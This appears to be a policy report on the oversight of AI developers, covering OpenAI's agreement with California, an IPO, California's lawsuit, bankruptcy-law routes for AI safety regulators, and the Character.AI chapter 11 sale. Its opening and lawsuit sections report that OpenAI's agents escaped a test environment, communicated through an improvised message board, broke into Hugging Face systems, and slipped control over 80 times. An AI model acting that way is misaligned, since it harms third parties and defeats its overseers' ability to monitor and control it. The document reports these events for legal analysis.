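A security breach tested this arrangement in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, OpenAI's agents had been communicating through an improvised message board since May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests could continue. OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI said that the safety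 committee would oversee the investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

The memorandum did not specifically require OpenAI to report an escaped model to the state. Its notice requirements with set deadlines cover only changes in control, charter terms and location.

Critics had already asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to reopen the agreement. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, wrote to him about evidence from the Musk trial. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any share offering, and a new review of whether the Foundation's board was independent enough. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported later that month that the coalition also wanted Bonta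 to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, and whether OpenAI had withheld details of it from his office.

The timing of that contract could matter under paragraph 22. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes it as a $20 billion deal, signed about two months after the memorandum, with a company in which three OpenAI directors or executives held personal stakes. If the parties were already negotiating in October 2025 and OpenAI did not tell the state, Bonta could argue that he did not know a material fact when he promised not to object. So far this is only the coalition's suspicion. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, wrote in July that Bonta's office had replied to their records request by confirming an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but they did not say what it covered.

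### The share offering

On the day the recapitalisation closed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a stock-market listing "the most likely path" for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI announced on 9 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially with the SEC. It added that it had not decided on the timing and that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026).

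OpenAI has since pushed the date back. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027. By 1 December the target was the first half of that year, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both figures were lower than it had sought in September, because investors had shown less interest than it expected.

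There is no public sign that OpenAI has given either state formal notice of the offering, and California's memorandum may not require notice. Paragraph 19 does not mention share sales. If the public buys ordinary shares that carry no vote on the appointment of directors, the Foundation keeps its control and its Class N rights stay as they are. The 21-day duty would apply if investors or their bankers insisted on weakening those rights before they bought. Weak demand makes that more likely, since OpenAI may have to offer better terms to sell the shares.

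Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on the mission, that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. That report was due around the end of October 2026.

Other states have no agreement with OpenAI and have had to raise their concerns with the SEC. On 12 May 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine colleagues asked it to vet OpenAI's filings carefully because they were worried about Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) explains that state pension funds could become "forced buyers" of the shares once index funds include them. The ten states therefore had a financial reason to raise their concerns, but the SEC was not required to respond.

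According to Aguilar and Bracy, EyesOnOpenAI went further and urged the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks in its governance. Even if the SEC did so, it would be checking what OpenAI tells investors, not whether the charity's control is strong enough.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into security incidents at the company, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

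On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and the for-profit company in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

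The complaint also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. According to the state, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered the subpoenas with some already public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI disputes this, saying it was transparent with Bonta's office and responded to its requests, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. No court has ruled on the allegations. Both accounts could be partly right, since OpenAI could have published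 a great deal about one attack and still withheld the details of 80 others.

The suit brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, but not for breach of the memorandum. Both laws apply to ordinary businesses, so California could bring a similar case against a developer that was never a charity. The state seeks a court order that would change how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The state may well argue for a much higher count, but the court order is likely to matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

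The subpoena dispute is the part of the case most relevant to the notice clause. About seven weeks passed between the late-September subpoena and the lawsuit. If the state's account is correct, its lawyers tried to get internal records for more than twice the 21-day notice period and had the legal power to compel them, but received little that was not already online.

OpenAI would have more reason to cooperate over a sale than in an investigation, where a company may gain from delay. Under paragraph 20, the 21-day period does not start until the notice is complete, so an incomplete notice would hold up the deal. California has this advantage only for the four events in paragraph 19. For everything else, including a licence of the weights or the early signs of insolvency, it would have to rely on what OpenAI volunteered at the regular meetings or go back to subpoenas.

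The lawsuit also puts Bonta in an awkward position, because he is asking a court to fine the Foundation, whose assets he is supposed to protect as the supervisor of charities.

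## Who may be heard when a company is in chapter 11

California's agreement with OpenAI depends on the Foundation's consent to a deal, but in chapter 11 a federal bankruptcy judge makes the final decision on who gets a company's assets. The judge follows the Bankruptcy Code and the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024). Neither mentions AI, so an agency responsible for AI safety would have to rely on rights that Congress and the courts created for other parties.

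### From filing to confirmed plan

A case usually starts when the company files a petition. The court clerk must promptly send a copy to the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases in the region. The company lists its 20 largest unsecured creditors and, normally within 14 days, files schedules of its assets, debts and contracts. For a privately held AI developer, these schedules may be the first public inventory of what it owns and which licences it depends on.

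Creditors receive notices in a chapter 11 case, and a few federal bodies receive the same ones. The Internal Revenue Service gets them in every case, and the SEC gets them if it has asked for them or entered an appearance. Another federal agency gets them if the company's filings show that it owes the United States a debt that arose through that agency. State regulators are not on the list. An AI safety agency would almost certainly learn of a well-known developer's bankruptcy, but it would have to watch the court docket for the later steps, some of which have short deadlines.

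Between 21 and 40 days after the filing, the US Trustee holds a meeting of creditors, where the company must answer questions under oath. A "party in interest", or full participant, can also ask the judge to order anyone to give evidence about the company's conduct and property. This would be valuable to an agency without its own subpoena power.

The company negotiates a plan of reorganisation and files it with a disclosure statement, which explains the plan to the people who will vote on it. Creditors get at least 28 days' notice of the hearing on this statement. The SEC and the US Trustee receive copies of both documents.

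Section 1125(d) of the Code gives some other regulators a limited right to speak at that hearing. An agency that enforces a disclosure law that would otherwise apply may argue that the statement is inadequate, but it may not appeal. The provision mainly suits securities regulators. An agency that enforces an AI transparency law might try to use it, but since the judge has to decide whether creditors know enough to vote, the agency would have to show why a safety problem matters to them financially. For example, an unreported incident could lead to large fines.

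Once the judge approves the statement, creditors and shareholders whose rights the plan affects vote on it. The judge then holds a confirmation hearing, again on at least 28 days' notice, at which any party in interest may object. If nobody objects in time, the judge may find without any evidence that the company proposed the plan in good faith and by lawful means. Even a single objector without a vote can therefore make the judge examine the plan more closely. A confirmation order normally takes effect after 14 days, which gives the losing side time to ask a higher court for a stay.

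These periods add up to a couple of months or more, but much of the bargaining may happen before the case begins. The Rules allow creditors to vote before the company files, so a public body may first receive notice after the main terms are settled.

### A section 363 sale

A sale under section 363 can be much quicker. The company asks the judge for permission to sell, often after signing a provisional deal with one bidder and proposing an auction to see if others will pay more. Creditors and the US Trustee get 21 days' notice, which the judge can shorten for good cause. The notice must describe the property and give the terms of any private sale and the deadline for objections.

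Unless the judge sets another deadline, objections are due at least seven days before the sale date. An agency that learned of the sale on the first day of a 21-day notice period would have two weeks to study the buyer, find experts and file its papers. That is a week less than California gets under its memorandum with OpenAI.

At the sale hearing, judges generally ask whether the company has a sound business reason to sell and has tried to get a good price. The U.S. Code does not require them to consider whether the buyer can handle the assets safely. Lenders with a claim on the assets can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash, so a creditor with no experience running AI systems could acquire the model weights.

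Antitrust officials have a firmer role. If the deal is large enough to require a merger filing, the parties must submit it to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait 15 days, unless the agencies or the court extend the period.

The judge's order approving a sale normally takes effect after 14 days, but the judge can waive the delay. Once the sale has closed, an appeal is usually of little use. Under section 363(m), a reversal does not affect the validity of a sale to a good-faith buyer, even if the buyer knew about the appeal, unless a court had put the sale on hold with a stay. An agency worried about model weights would therefore need a stay before closing.

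A company that keeps operating in chapter 11 may sell or lease property in the ordinary course of business without notice or a hearing. For an AI developer, that clearly covers selling subscriptions. A developer that regularly licensed its weights to corporate customers could argue that another such licence was also ordinary. A first transfer of its most capable model to a competitor would be much harder to defend as ordinary.

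### The public bodies with a right to speak

The table shows who may be heard under the present rules.

| Who | On what subject | May they appeal? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Any issue in a chapter 11 case | No | Section 1109(a) |
| US Trustee | Any issue, but may not file a plan | Yes; the Code does not forbid it | Section 307 |
| Parties in interest, including creditors and shareholders | Any issue | Generally, if the order harms them | Section 1109(b) |
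| Federal, state and local transport regulators | Any issue in a railroad's case | No | Section 1164 |
| State attorney general | The interests of consumer creditors, if the judge finds this in the public interest | No | Rule 2018(b) |
| State attorney general | Transfers of a nonprofit's property | Not specified | Section 1221(d) of the 2005 bankruptcy act |
| Agencies that enforce disclosure laws | Whether the disclosure statement is adequate | No | Section 1125(d) |
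| Privacy ombudsman | A proposed sale of personal data | Not specified | Section 332 |
| Any other interested entity | Whatever the judge permits | Depends on the permission and the order | Rule 2018(a) |

When the law names a regulator, it usually allows the regulator to be heard but not to appeal. The SEC, which once had a larger role, can therefore try to persuade the judge but cannot win concessions by threatening a long appeal.

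Under the U.S. Code's *United States trustee* (2017), the US Trustee may raise any issue in any bankruptcy case. When debtors in one case argued that this right covered only duties listed in another statute, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Georgia found no such limit in the Code or the case law. The US Trustee can also appeal, and in 2024 won a Supreme Court ruling that overturned the bankruptcy plan of the drug maker Purdue Pharma. But the office's job is to protect the bankruptcy process, and it has no special knowledge of AI.

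State attorneys general have a narrower right under Rule 2018(b), which lets them speak for consumers who are creditors. A subscriber who paid for a year in advance could be such a creditor, but a user of a free chatbot generally is not, nor is a member of the public who fears what a new owner might do with the model.

### What makes someone a party in interest

The leading case on parties in interest is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Truck Insurance Exchange v. Kaiser Gypsum Co.* (2024). Truck insured two companies that had sold asbestos products and then filed for chapter 11. Their plan required people with uninsured claims to disclose related claims, as a check on fraud. It did not require this of people with insured claims, for which Truck had to pay up to $500,000 each. Truck objected, but the lower courts held that it was not a party in interest because the plan did not change its obligations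 under the insurance contracts.

The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that judges should ask whether the bankruptcy might directly affect the party, not whether a particular plan does. It also pointed out that neither the companies nor the claimants had an incentive to limit the cost of claims after the bankruptcy, so Truck might be the only participant with a reason to identify problems with the plan. A party in interest gets "neither a vote nor a veto", but it can object to the plan and ask the judge to appoint a trustee to replace the company's managers.

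The Court declined to define the outer limits of "party in interest", and Truck's interest was financial, like those of the parties the Code lists. In December 2024, a New York bankruptcy court held in the case of the Roman Catholic Diocese of Syracuse that parties must still meet the ordinary constitutional and prudential requirements for standing, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 1109*. Constitutional standing generally requires a concrete injury.

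Asbestos diseases can take 40 years to appear, so the Code also requires the court to appoint a representative for future claimants before it channels their claims into a trust. People whom a model might injure after a sale are in a similar position, but this rule covers only asbestos. It also protects future claimants' right to compensation and does not deal with preventing injury.

### The privacy ombudsman

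Congress has provided for one independent person to speak for the public in section 363 sales, the consumer privacy ombudsman, whose role covers only personal data. In 2000 the failed online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell children's names and birthdays, although its privacy policy had promised never to do so. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and the two sides settled on conditions for a sale. The furniture retailer Living.com reached a similar settlement with the Texas attorney general, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Congress responded by creating the ombudsman role in 2005.

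A consumer privacy ombudsman is needed when a company wants to sell personal data in breach of a privacy policy that was in force when it filed for bankruptcy. The judge must then order the US Trustee to appoint a disinterested person to the role at least seven days before the hearing. Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer privacy ombudsman* (2020), the ombudsman may speak at the hearing and can advise on what consumers would gain or lose and how to reduce the harm. The judge may approve the sale after considering the circumstances, unless someone shows that it would break another law.

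*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, finds that the privacy ombudsman system has worked poorly. Ombudsmen cannot ask the court to appoint them. Companies have an incentive to avoid them, and some hire their own privacy experts before asking the court to approve a sale. Many reports copy earlier ones, and one ombudsman reused parts of a report on Chrysler in a report on General Motors about a month later. The median ombudsman in cases up to mid-2020 worked about 30 hours and charged about $14,000.

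The note's best example is the bankruptcy of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender with data on about 600,000 customers. Celsius argued that it did not need an ombudsman because the sale would comply with its policy, but the judge appointed one. The ombudsman's 86-page report recommended leaving some inactive accounts out of the sale and requiring the buyer to meet industry security standards. She charged about $127,000, which is small compared with the value of a frontier developer. The case suggests that a determined judge and a well-paid expert can make an advisory role useful.

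Parties to a sale may still resist an ombudsman's advice if it lowers the price. When the bookseller Borders wanted to sell customer data to Barnes & Noble, the ombudsman proposed requiring customers to opt in before some of it could be sold. Barnes & Noble replied that most customers would ignore the request, which would destroy the value of the deal. The ombudsman had no veto, although the note finds that judges tend to defer to ombudsmen.

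Selling an AI developer's records of users' conversations could easily require an ombudsman, but selling model weights probably would not. The Code defines personally identifiable information by details that consumers have provided, such as names, addresses and card numbers. These rules fit even training data poorly. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* asks how an ombudsman should assess data that a buyer will use to shape a model's outputs rather than to contact customers. An ombudsman could warn that a model might reveal private conversations, but the statute does not call for an assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

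### When the bankrupt company is a charity

Charities have stronger protection, which Congress also added in 2005. Section 363(d)(1) allows a nonprofit to sell property in bankruptcy only in accordance with the law that governs such transfers outside bankruptcy. Section 1129(a)(16) sets the same condition for transfers under a plan, and section 541(f) applies it when a tax-exempt charity transfers property to an entity that is not such a charity. Creditors also cannot force a nonprofit into bankruptcy, according to the U.S. Code (2024).

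These rules preserve any veto that state law already provides, but they do not create a new one. A California charity that must give the attorney general 20 days' notice of a sale would still have to do so in chapter 11, and the consent rule for hospitals should continue to apply. The 2005 act also gives a right to be heard to the attorney general of any state where the charity is incorporated, was formed or does business.

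For OpenAI, the effect of the nonprofit rules depends on which entity goes bankrupt. If the Foundation filed, it could transfer its shares only as charity law allows, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could both be heard. But when a developer has huge computing bills, the company that pays them is the one more likely to run out of money. OpenAI Group is a commercial corporation, so the nonprofit rules would not protect the model weights it holds.

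The Foundation could still be heard in that case, because the Code lists shareholders among the parties in interest. California and Delaware could press it to object to an unsafe sale, and its directors would have to consider its charitable mission. But most of those directors also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation might well be reluctant to oppose the company's own sale.

### Enforcing the law against a bankrupt company

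A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Section 362(b)(4), the police-power exception, lets governments keep enforcing laws that protect the public. They can obtain and enforce orders to stop dangerous conduct, but they cannot use the exception to collect money.

The National Law Review uses two decisions of the federal appeals court that covers Delaware to explain the limits on what a state can do when a company is bankrupt. In *Penn Terra* (1984), the court let Pennsylvania enforce an environmental injunction against a coal-mining company because the state was trying to prevent future harm, even though complying would use up money that creditors might otherwise receive. Under *Mystic Tank Lines* (2008), a state may establish that a bankrupt company is liable, but it cannot collect the judgment from the company's assets outside the bankruptcy process.

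A duty to fix a continuing danger can outlast the bankruptcy. In *Torwico Electronics* (1993), the Third Circuit held that an order to deal with an ongoing environmental hazard was not a debt that bankruptcy could wipe out. The Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), where the debtor had lost possession of the polluted site and the state was in effect asking for money. By analogy, an order to secure model weights that a developer still holds looks like *Torwico*, while a demand that it pay for an earlier breach looks more like *Kovacs*.

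The exception lifts only the automatic halt, so the bankruptcy judge can still block a particular government action if there are separate grounds to do so. In a sale, an injunction against the seller does not automatically bind the buyer. The buyer may also escape some liability for what the seller did under a "free and clear" order, as happened with employment discrimination claims in the sale of Trans World Airlines. The buyer remains responsible for its own conduct after the sale, so a regulator can act against a new owner that runs the model unlawfully.

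### Routes for an AI safety agency

The most ambitious argument is that an AI safety agency is itself a party in interest. *Truck* helps, because the Court read the term broadly and valued a participant who would notice problems that others had no reason to raise. A safety agency might be the only such participant in a quick sale of model weights. But the agency would have no money at stake, and Congress deliberately left the SEC out of the "party in interest" category in the U.S. Code. If the SEC needed its own provision, a judge could reasonably conclude that an agency Congress never mentioned has no automatic right to be heard. An agency with no power to enforce any law would probably lose this argument.

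An agency has a much stronger case for being heard if it has a claim against the company. The Code makes creditors parties in interest, even if their claims are disputed or the amounts haven't been fixed. An unpaid penalty for breaking a safety law would therefore give the agency the right to be heard on any issue. On paper, its position would be stronger than the SEC's, because it could appeal orders that harmed its interests as a creditor. Its right to appeal on safety grounds alone would be less certain. The company might also try to remove the agency from the case by contesting the penalty or offering to pay it.

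The Bankruptcy Code defines a claim as a right to payment, or a right to performance whose breach would give rise to a right to payment. A safety promise that creates no right to payment when broken would not qualify. The commitments Anthropic made to the Commerce Department might not meet the definition, even if the company broke them. A department that had prepaid for access to a developer's models would have a better case, but it would hold that claim as a customer rather than a regulator.

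An agency does not need a claim to use the police-power exception, but it must have a law to enforce. If a statute required developers to secure their weights, a regulator could seek an order against careless handling of them during an auction. It would have little basis for objecting to a buyer that merely seemed irresponsible, unless a law restricted who could own a model.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how these two routes can combine. If OpenAI Group filed for chapter 11 while the case was pending, the state could probably continue to seek an order changing how the company tests its models. It could also ask the court to set penalties, though it would have to collect them through the bankruptcy. Its demand for penalties would make it a creditor with a disputed claim, so it could also be heard on the sale of the model weights. A state that had not accused the company of wrongdoing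 would not have this claim.

An agency without a claim or a law to enforce can ask to intervene under Rule 2018(a), which allows a judge to admit any "interested entity" for good cause. It could limit its request to one subject, such as the security of the weights while bidders inspect them. This may be the most realistic option for a purely advisory body, because the judge can limit the agency's role and need not decide whether it is a party in interest. But the judge can also refuse, and in a 21-day sale the agency would lose part of that time to arguing for the right to speak.

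A federal agency could instead work through the Justice Department, which can file a statement of the United States' interest in a pending case. The agency could also take its concerns to the US Trustee, who can speak in the case without permission and can appeal. State agencies could approach the US Trustee too, but whichever route an agency took, federal officials would decide whether to raise the issue.

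## The Character.AI bankruptcy of 2026

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Over the next eight weeks, attorneys general from most US states tried to influence who would get its technology, service and users' conversations. They had no veto, so they could only use their rights under bankruptcy law to speak and object.

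The case is an imperfect guide to the sale of a frontier developer. Character.AI's founders left for Google in 2024 under a licence-and-hire deal. The company then stopped developing its own models and relied on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It therefore had no frontier model to sell. Its main attractions were an app with more than 20 million monthly users and a huge store of intimate conversations. The states' arguments were about children and privacy rather than dangerous capabilities.

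### A deal arranged before the filing

Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month before it filed. Its investment banker had approached 28 possible buyers. National Law Review reports that they liked the product and its users, but that the lawsuits and investigations put them off.

In September, Disney hired most of Character.AI's staff but let them keep the company running through the bankruptcy. It also paid $7.5 million towards a technology licence, of which $2 million was refundable, according to Infobae's *Disney pagará USD 20 millones a Character.AI por una licencia* (2026). It would owe another $12.5 million at closing. The $20 million total would buy a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive licence to code, documentation and patents, including the systems for moderating chats and checking users' ages. Disney would not acquire the consumer apps, the finished conversational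 models, the training data or the user data.

Disney required the deal to go through bankruptcy because of Character.AI's shrinking cash and its legal and regulatory risks, according to Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. Google's experience may help explain why. When a mother sued Google and Character.AI over her son's suicide, Google argued that the two companies were separate. The judge still found enough grounds for a claim that Google had aided the harm, according to Infobae.

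A bankruptcy judge can give a buyer more protection. Disney drafted an order stating that it was not a continuation of Character.AI and barring claimants, including regulators, from pursuing it over the company's past. It made an acceptable order of this kind a condition of closing. John Newman, a law professor and former deputy director of the Federal Trade Commission's competition bureau, told reporters that decades of corporate law exist to stop buyers from taking a company's assets and discarding its liabilities. He thought those rules were not designed for a deal structured like Disney's.

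Disney hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the licence, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. This money goes to the employees rather than to the bankruptcy estate, so neither the company's creditors nor a state that wins a penalty can claim a share. A judge can refuse to approve the licence but cannot transfer the employees to another bidder.

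### The October notice

On 14 October, the day of the first court hearing, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a "notice of interest and reservation of rights". In such a notice, states tell the court and any bidders what they will expect from a sale and keep the right to object later, but do not yet ask the judge to block anything. The states said they were acting early partly because bankruptcy cases move quickly, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*.

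According to the notice, investigators had screenshots of chatbots encouraging minors to hide self-harm and, in some cases, to kill their parents. Consumer groups had tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised to keep everything they shared private. A company spokesperson responded that the filing did not accurately reflect the platform's safety.

The states had a stronger basis for taking part in the case than an AI safety agency would have. Kentucky had already sued Character.AI for money as well as an injunction, which made the state a creditor with a disputed claim. In all, 46 states and territories were investigating the company, so many others could argue that they might be owed penalties.

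Abigail Ryan, a lawyer for the states, told Judge Brendan Shannon that they were negotiating a settlement with Character.AI and would work with buyers on safeguards. The company's lawyer, Erin Fay, said that she had heard the states' concerns "loud and clear" but that nobody had yet offered to buy the user data or the chatbot business, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

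On 23 October the states objected to the proposed auction rules. They argued that the process favoured Disney, whose hiring had made the company less attractive to anyone else. The US Trustee also objected. Judge Shannon let the sale process go ahead, and on 4 November he issued an order approving the bidding rules, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). He did not approve the liability releases that Disney and the departing staff had negotiated, leaving them for a possible later ruling.

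Character.AI also issued a 48-page form contract for anyone who wanted the assets outside Disney's licence. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract omitted all nine conditions that the 39 states and the District had set. The October notice had warned bidders about the states' demands but did not bind anyone to meet them. The states could make the conditions binding only by persuading a bidder to accept them or the judge to write them into the sale order.

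### A privacy ombudsman with a narrow brief

On 28 October the US Trustee told the judge that he must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman. Whether the appointment was required depended on Character.AI's privacy policy, which was ambiguous. The policy allowed the company to disclose information in a sale of its assets, but another notice on its website said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

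The judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman on 17 November. He chose between two drafts of the order and signed the company's, which gave the ombudsman a narrower role than the states had proposed, according to *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026). The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson the next day. She had 13 days before the auction and 19 before the hearing at which the judge was due to decide on the sale.

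Alaska's acting attorney general, Cori Mills, credited the coalition of states with helping to secure the appointment, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*. It is hard to tell how much difference the states made, because the US Trustee was also asking for the appointment.

Officials had won a similar dispute the year before. The DNA-testing company 23andMe, which had served more than 15 million customers, filed for bankruptcy in Missouri in March 2025 and offered to hire its own "data representative" to review a sale of customers' genetic data. Federal and state officials wanted an independent ombudsman instead, and the company agreed to one, according to Bloomberg's *23andMe Agrees to Back a Privacy Advocate for Customer DNA Data* (2025).

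The 23andMe ombudsman had to report on whether a sale would comply with federal law and serve customers' interests. The ombudsman also reviewed the company's cybersecurity and how any buyer would protect the data. A safety agency would want to ask similar questions about a buyer of model weights, such as who could access the files and how well the buyer would protect them.

The timing was also better at 23andMe, which accepted an ombudsman while it was still looking for an opening bidder, so buyers knew about the review before they committed to a price. Character.AI's ombudsman started work four days after the company chose an opening bidder for its user data.

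### The bidder without a name

That bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. On 14 November, one day after the LLC was created, Character.AI selected it as the "stalking horse" for everything Disney did not want. A stalking horse makes the first offer in a bankruptcy auction, which sets the minimum price. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's obligations. It would receive a $350,000 break-up fee if another bidder won.

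The contract did not identify a parent company or investors. On 19 November, Character.AI asked the judge to let it keep the backer's name confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal investment plans and make it harder for the buyer to compete, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. The states objected to this secrecy and complained that the contract did not restrict what the buyer could do with the data after closing, including reselling it.

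By 24 November a court filing had disclosed that the money came from an affiliate of the investment firm Octave. Russ (2026), in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*, reported that the judge then said he would approve Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder. The states had probably helped to bring about the disclosure. But they could not tell from the name alone whether Octave could run a chatbot service safely, and they had no right to refuse it if it could not.

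### The legal case against the sale

In the week of 19 November, the states asked the judge to halt the Disney sale, arguing that Disney had secured the deal before the bankruptcy began, according to *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale* (Archer, 2026). On 20 November, a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general filed an objection to the Smirks and Pangs deal.

The attorneys general based their objection on section 959(b) of title 28 of the US Code, which requires a company operating in bankruptcy to manage its property according to state law. State privacy laws restrict the sale of sensitive conversations, especially those with minors. According to *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully 2026), they also argued that the platform could not be transferred without the safeguards in state consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws.

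This argument would preserve much state regulation in a bankruptcy sale. Its weak point is that section 959(b) concerns how a company manages and operates its property, so Character.AI could answer that selling a business is different from operating it.

The states also relied on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which generally forbids companies from disclosing the data of children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. This argument does not depend on section 959(b), because the bankruptcy rules on personal data separately bar unlawful sales. But the Act does not cover teenagers or adults, so for them the states had to rely on their own laws and on the company's promises.

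### The models built from the chats

In their November objection, the states asked Judge Shannon to exclude from the sale both certain categories of sensitive data and the models that Character.AI had trained on that data.

Character.AI acknowledges that it trains its models on users' interactions. Kentucky alleges that the company used the personal disclosures of children under 13 without valid parental consent. If so, deleting the chats would not fully solve the problem, because a trained model can retain some of the personal information in its training data, and people can sometimes extract it. The company would also keep the commercial benefit of having used the data.

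The states cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models. In 2022, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy children's data and any models built from it. The photo app Everalbum also had to destroy models built from biometric data (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

These precedents support the remedy more than the procedure. The commission was enforcing the law against companies it accused of breaking it, whereas Judge Shannon would have to exclude models from a sale before any court had decided whether Character.AI had trained them unlawfully. But excluding a model is less drastic than destroying it, and the evidence may already exist. According to the states, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from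 and which consents applied. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until someone has reviewed those records thoroughly.

This part of the case matters most for frontier developers because a state with no authority over AI safety could use privacy law to contest a sale of model weights. The consequences could also be much greater for them. If Character.AI's models are adapted from open ones, as seems likely, a buyer could download the originals again and lose only the later training. A frontier developer that had trained its main model from scratch on unlawful data would have no earlier version free of that data, and its creditors would fight such an objection hard.

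### The result of the auction

The auction took place on 1 December as planned, and Character.AI announced the winners the next day. CNA reports that Smirks and Pangs won the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million including other consideration, and that Disney won its licence for the original $20 million. The deal with Smirks and Pangs excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

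The table shows where the states' main November requests stood on 5 December.

| What the states asked for | Position on 5 December |
|---|---|
| Halt Disney's licence | Undecided; Disney needs the judge's approval |
| Reject Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder | The judge said he would approve it after the disclosure of its backer |
| Refuse the $350,000 break-up fee | No longer important, since Smirks and Pangs won |
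| Keep children's chats out of the sale | Included in the announced terms |
| Keep out adults' chats about health or self-harm | Not in the announced terms; adult accounts move with the platform |
| Keep out models trained on sensitive chats | Unclear; the announced exclusion covers accounts and "associated data" |

The exclusion of children's data is a real gain, and the states' pressure very likely contributed to it. But the concession may have cost little money. Character.AI had banned teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025, so their accounts were probably worth little to a buyer. The winning cash bid was still almost two and a half times the opening offer.

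About 2.1 million of the 21 million US accounts in the sale belonged to registered minors, so roughly nine in ten can still be transferred. Some of those may belong to children who gave a false date of birth. The company holds both the ages users declared and those it inferred from their behaviour, and the number of children protected could depend on which it uses.

Character.AI says the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The company says adults' information is moving with the platform so that they can keep using their accounts. The distinction is fair, since a company that wants to keep its subscribers has more reason to guard their chats than a data broker would. But the new owner could later change its plans or run out of money itself.

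The price of Disney's licence did not rise. This is consistent with the states' claim that Disney had deterred its rivals by hiring the staff, but also with a simpler explanation, that few companies wanted a non-exclusive licence to the technology of a failing chatbot business.

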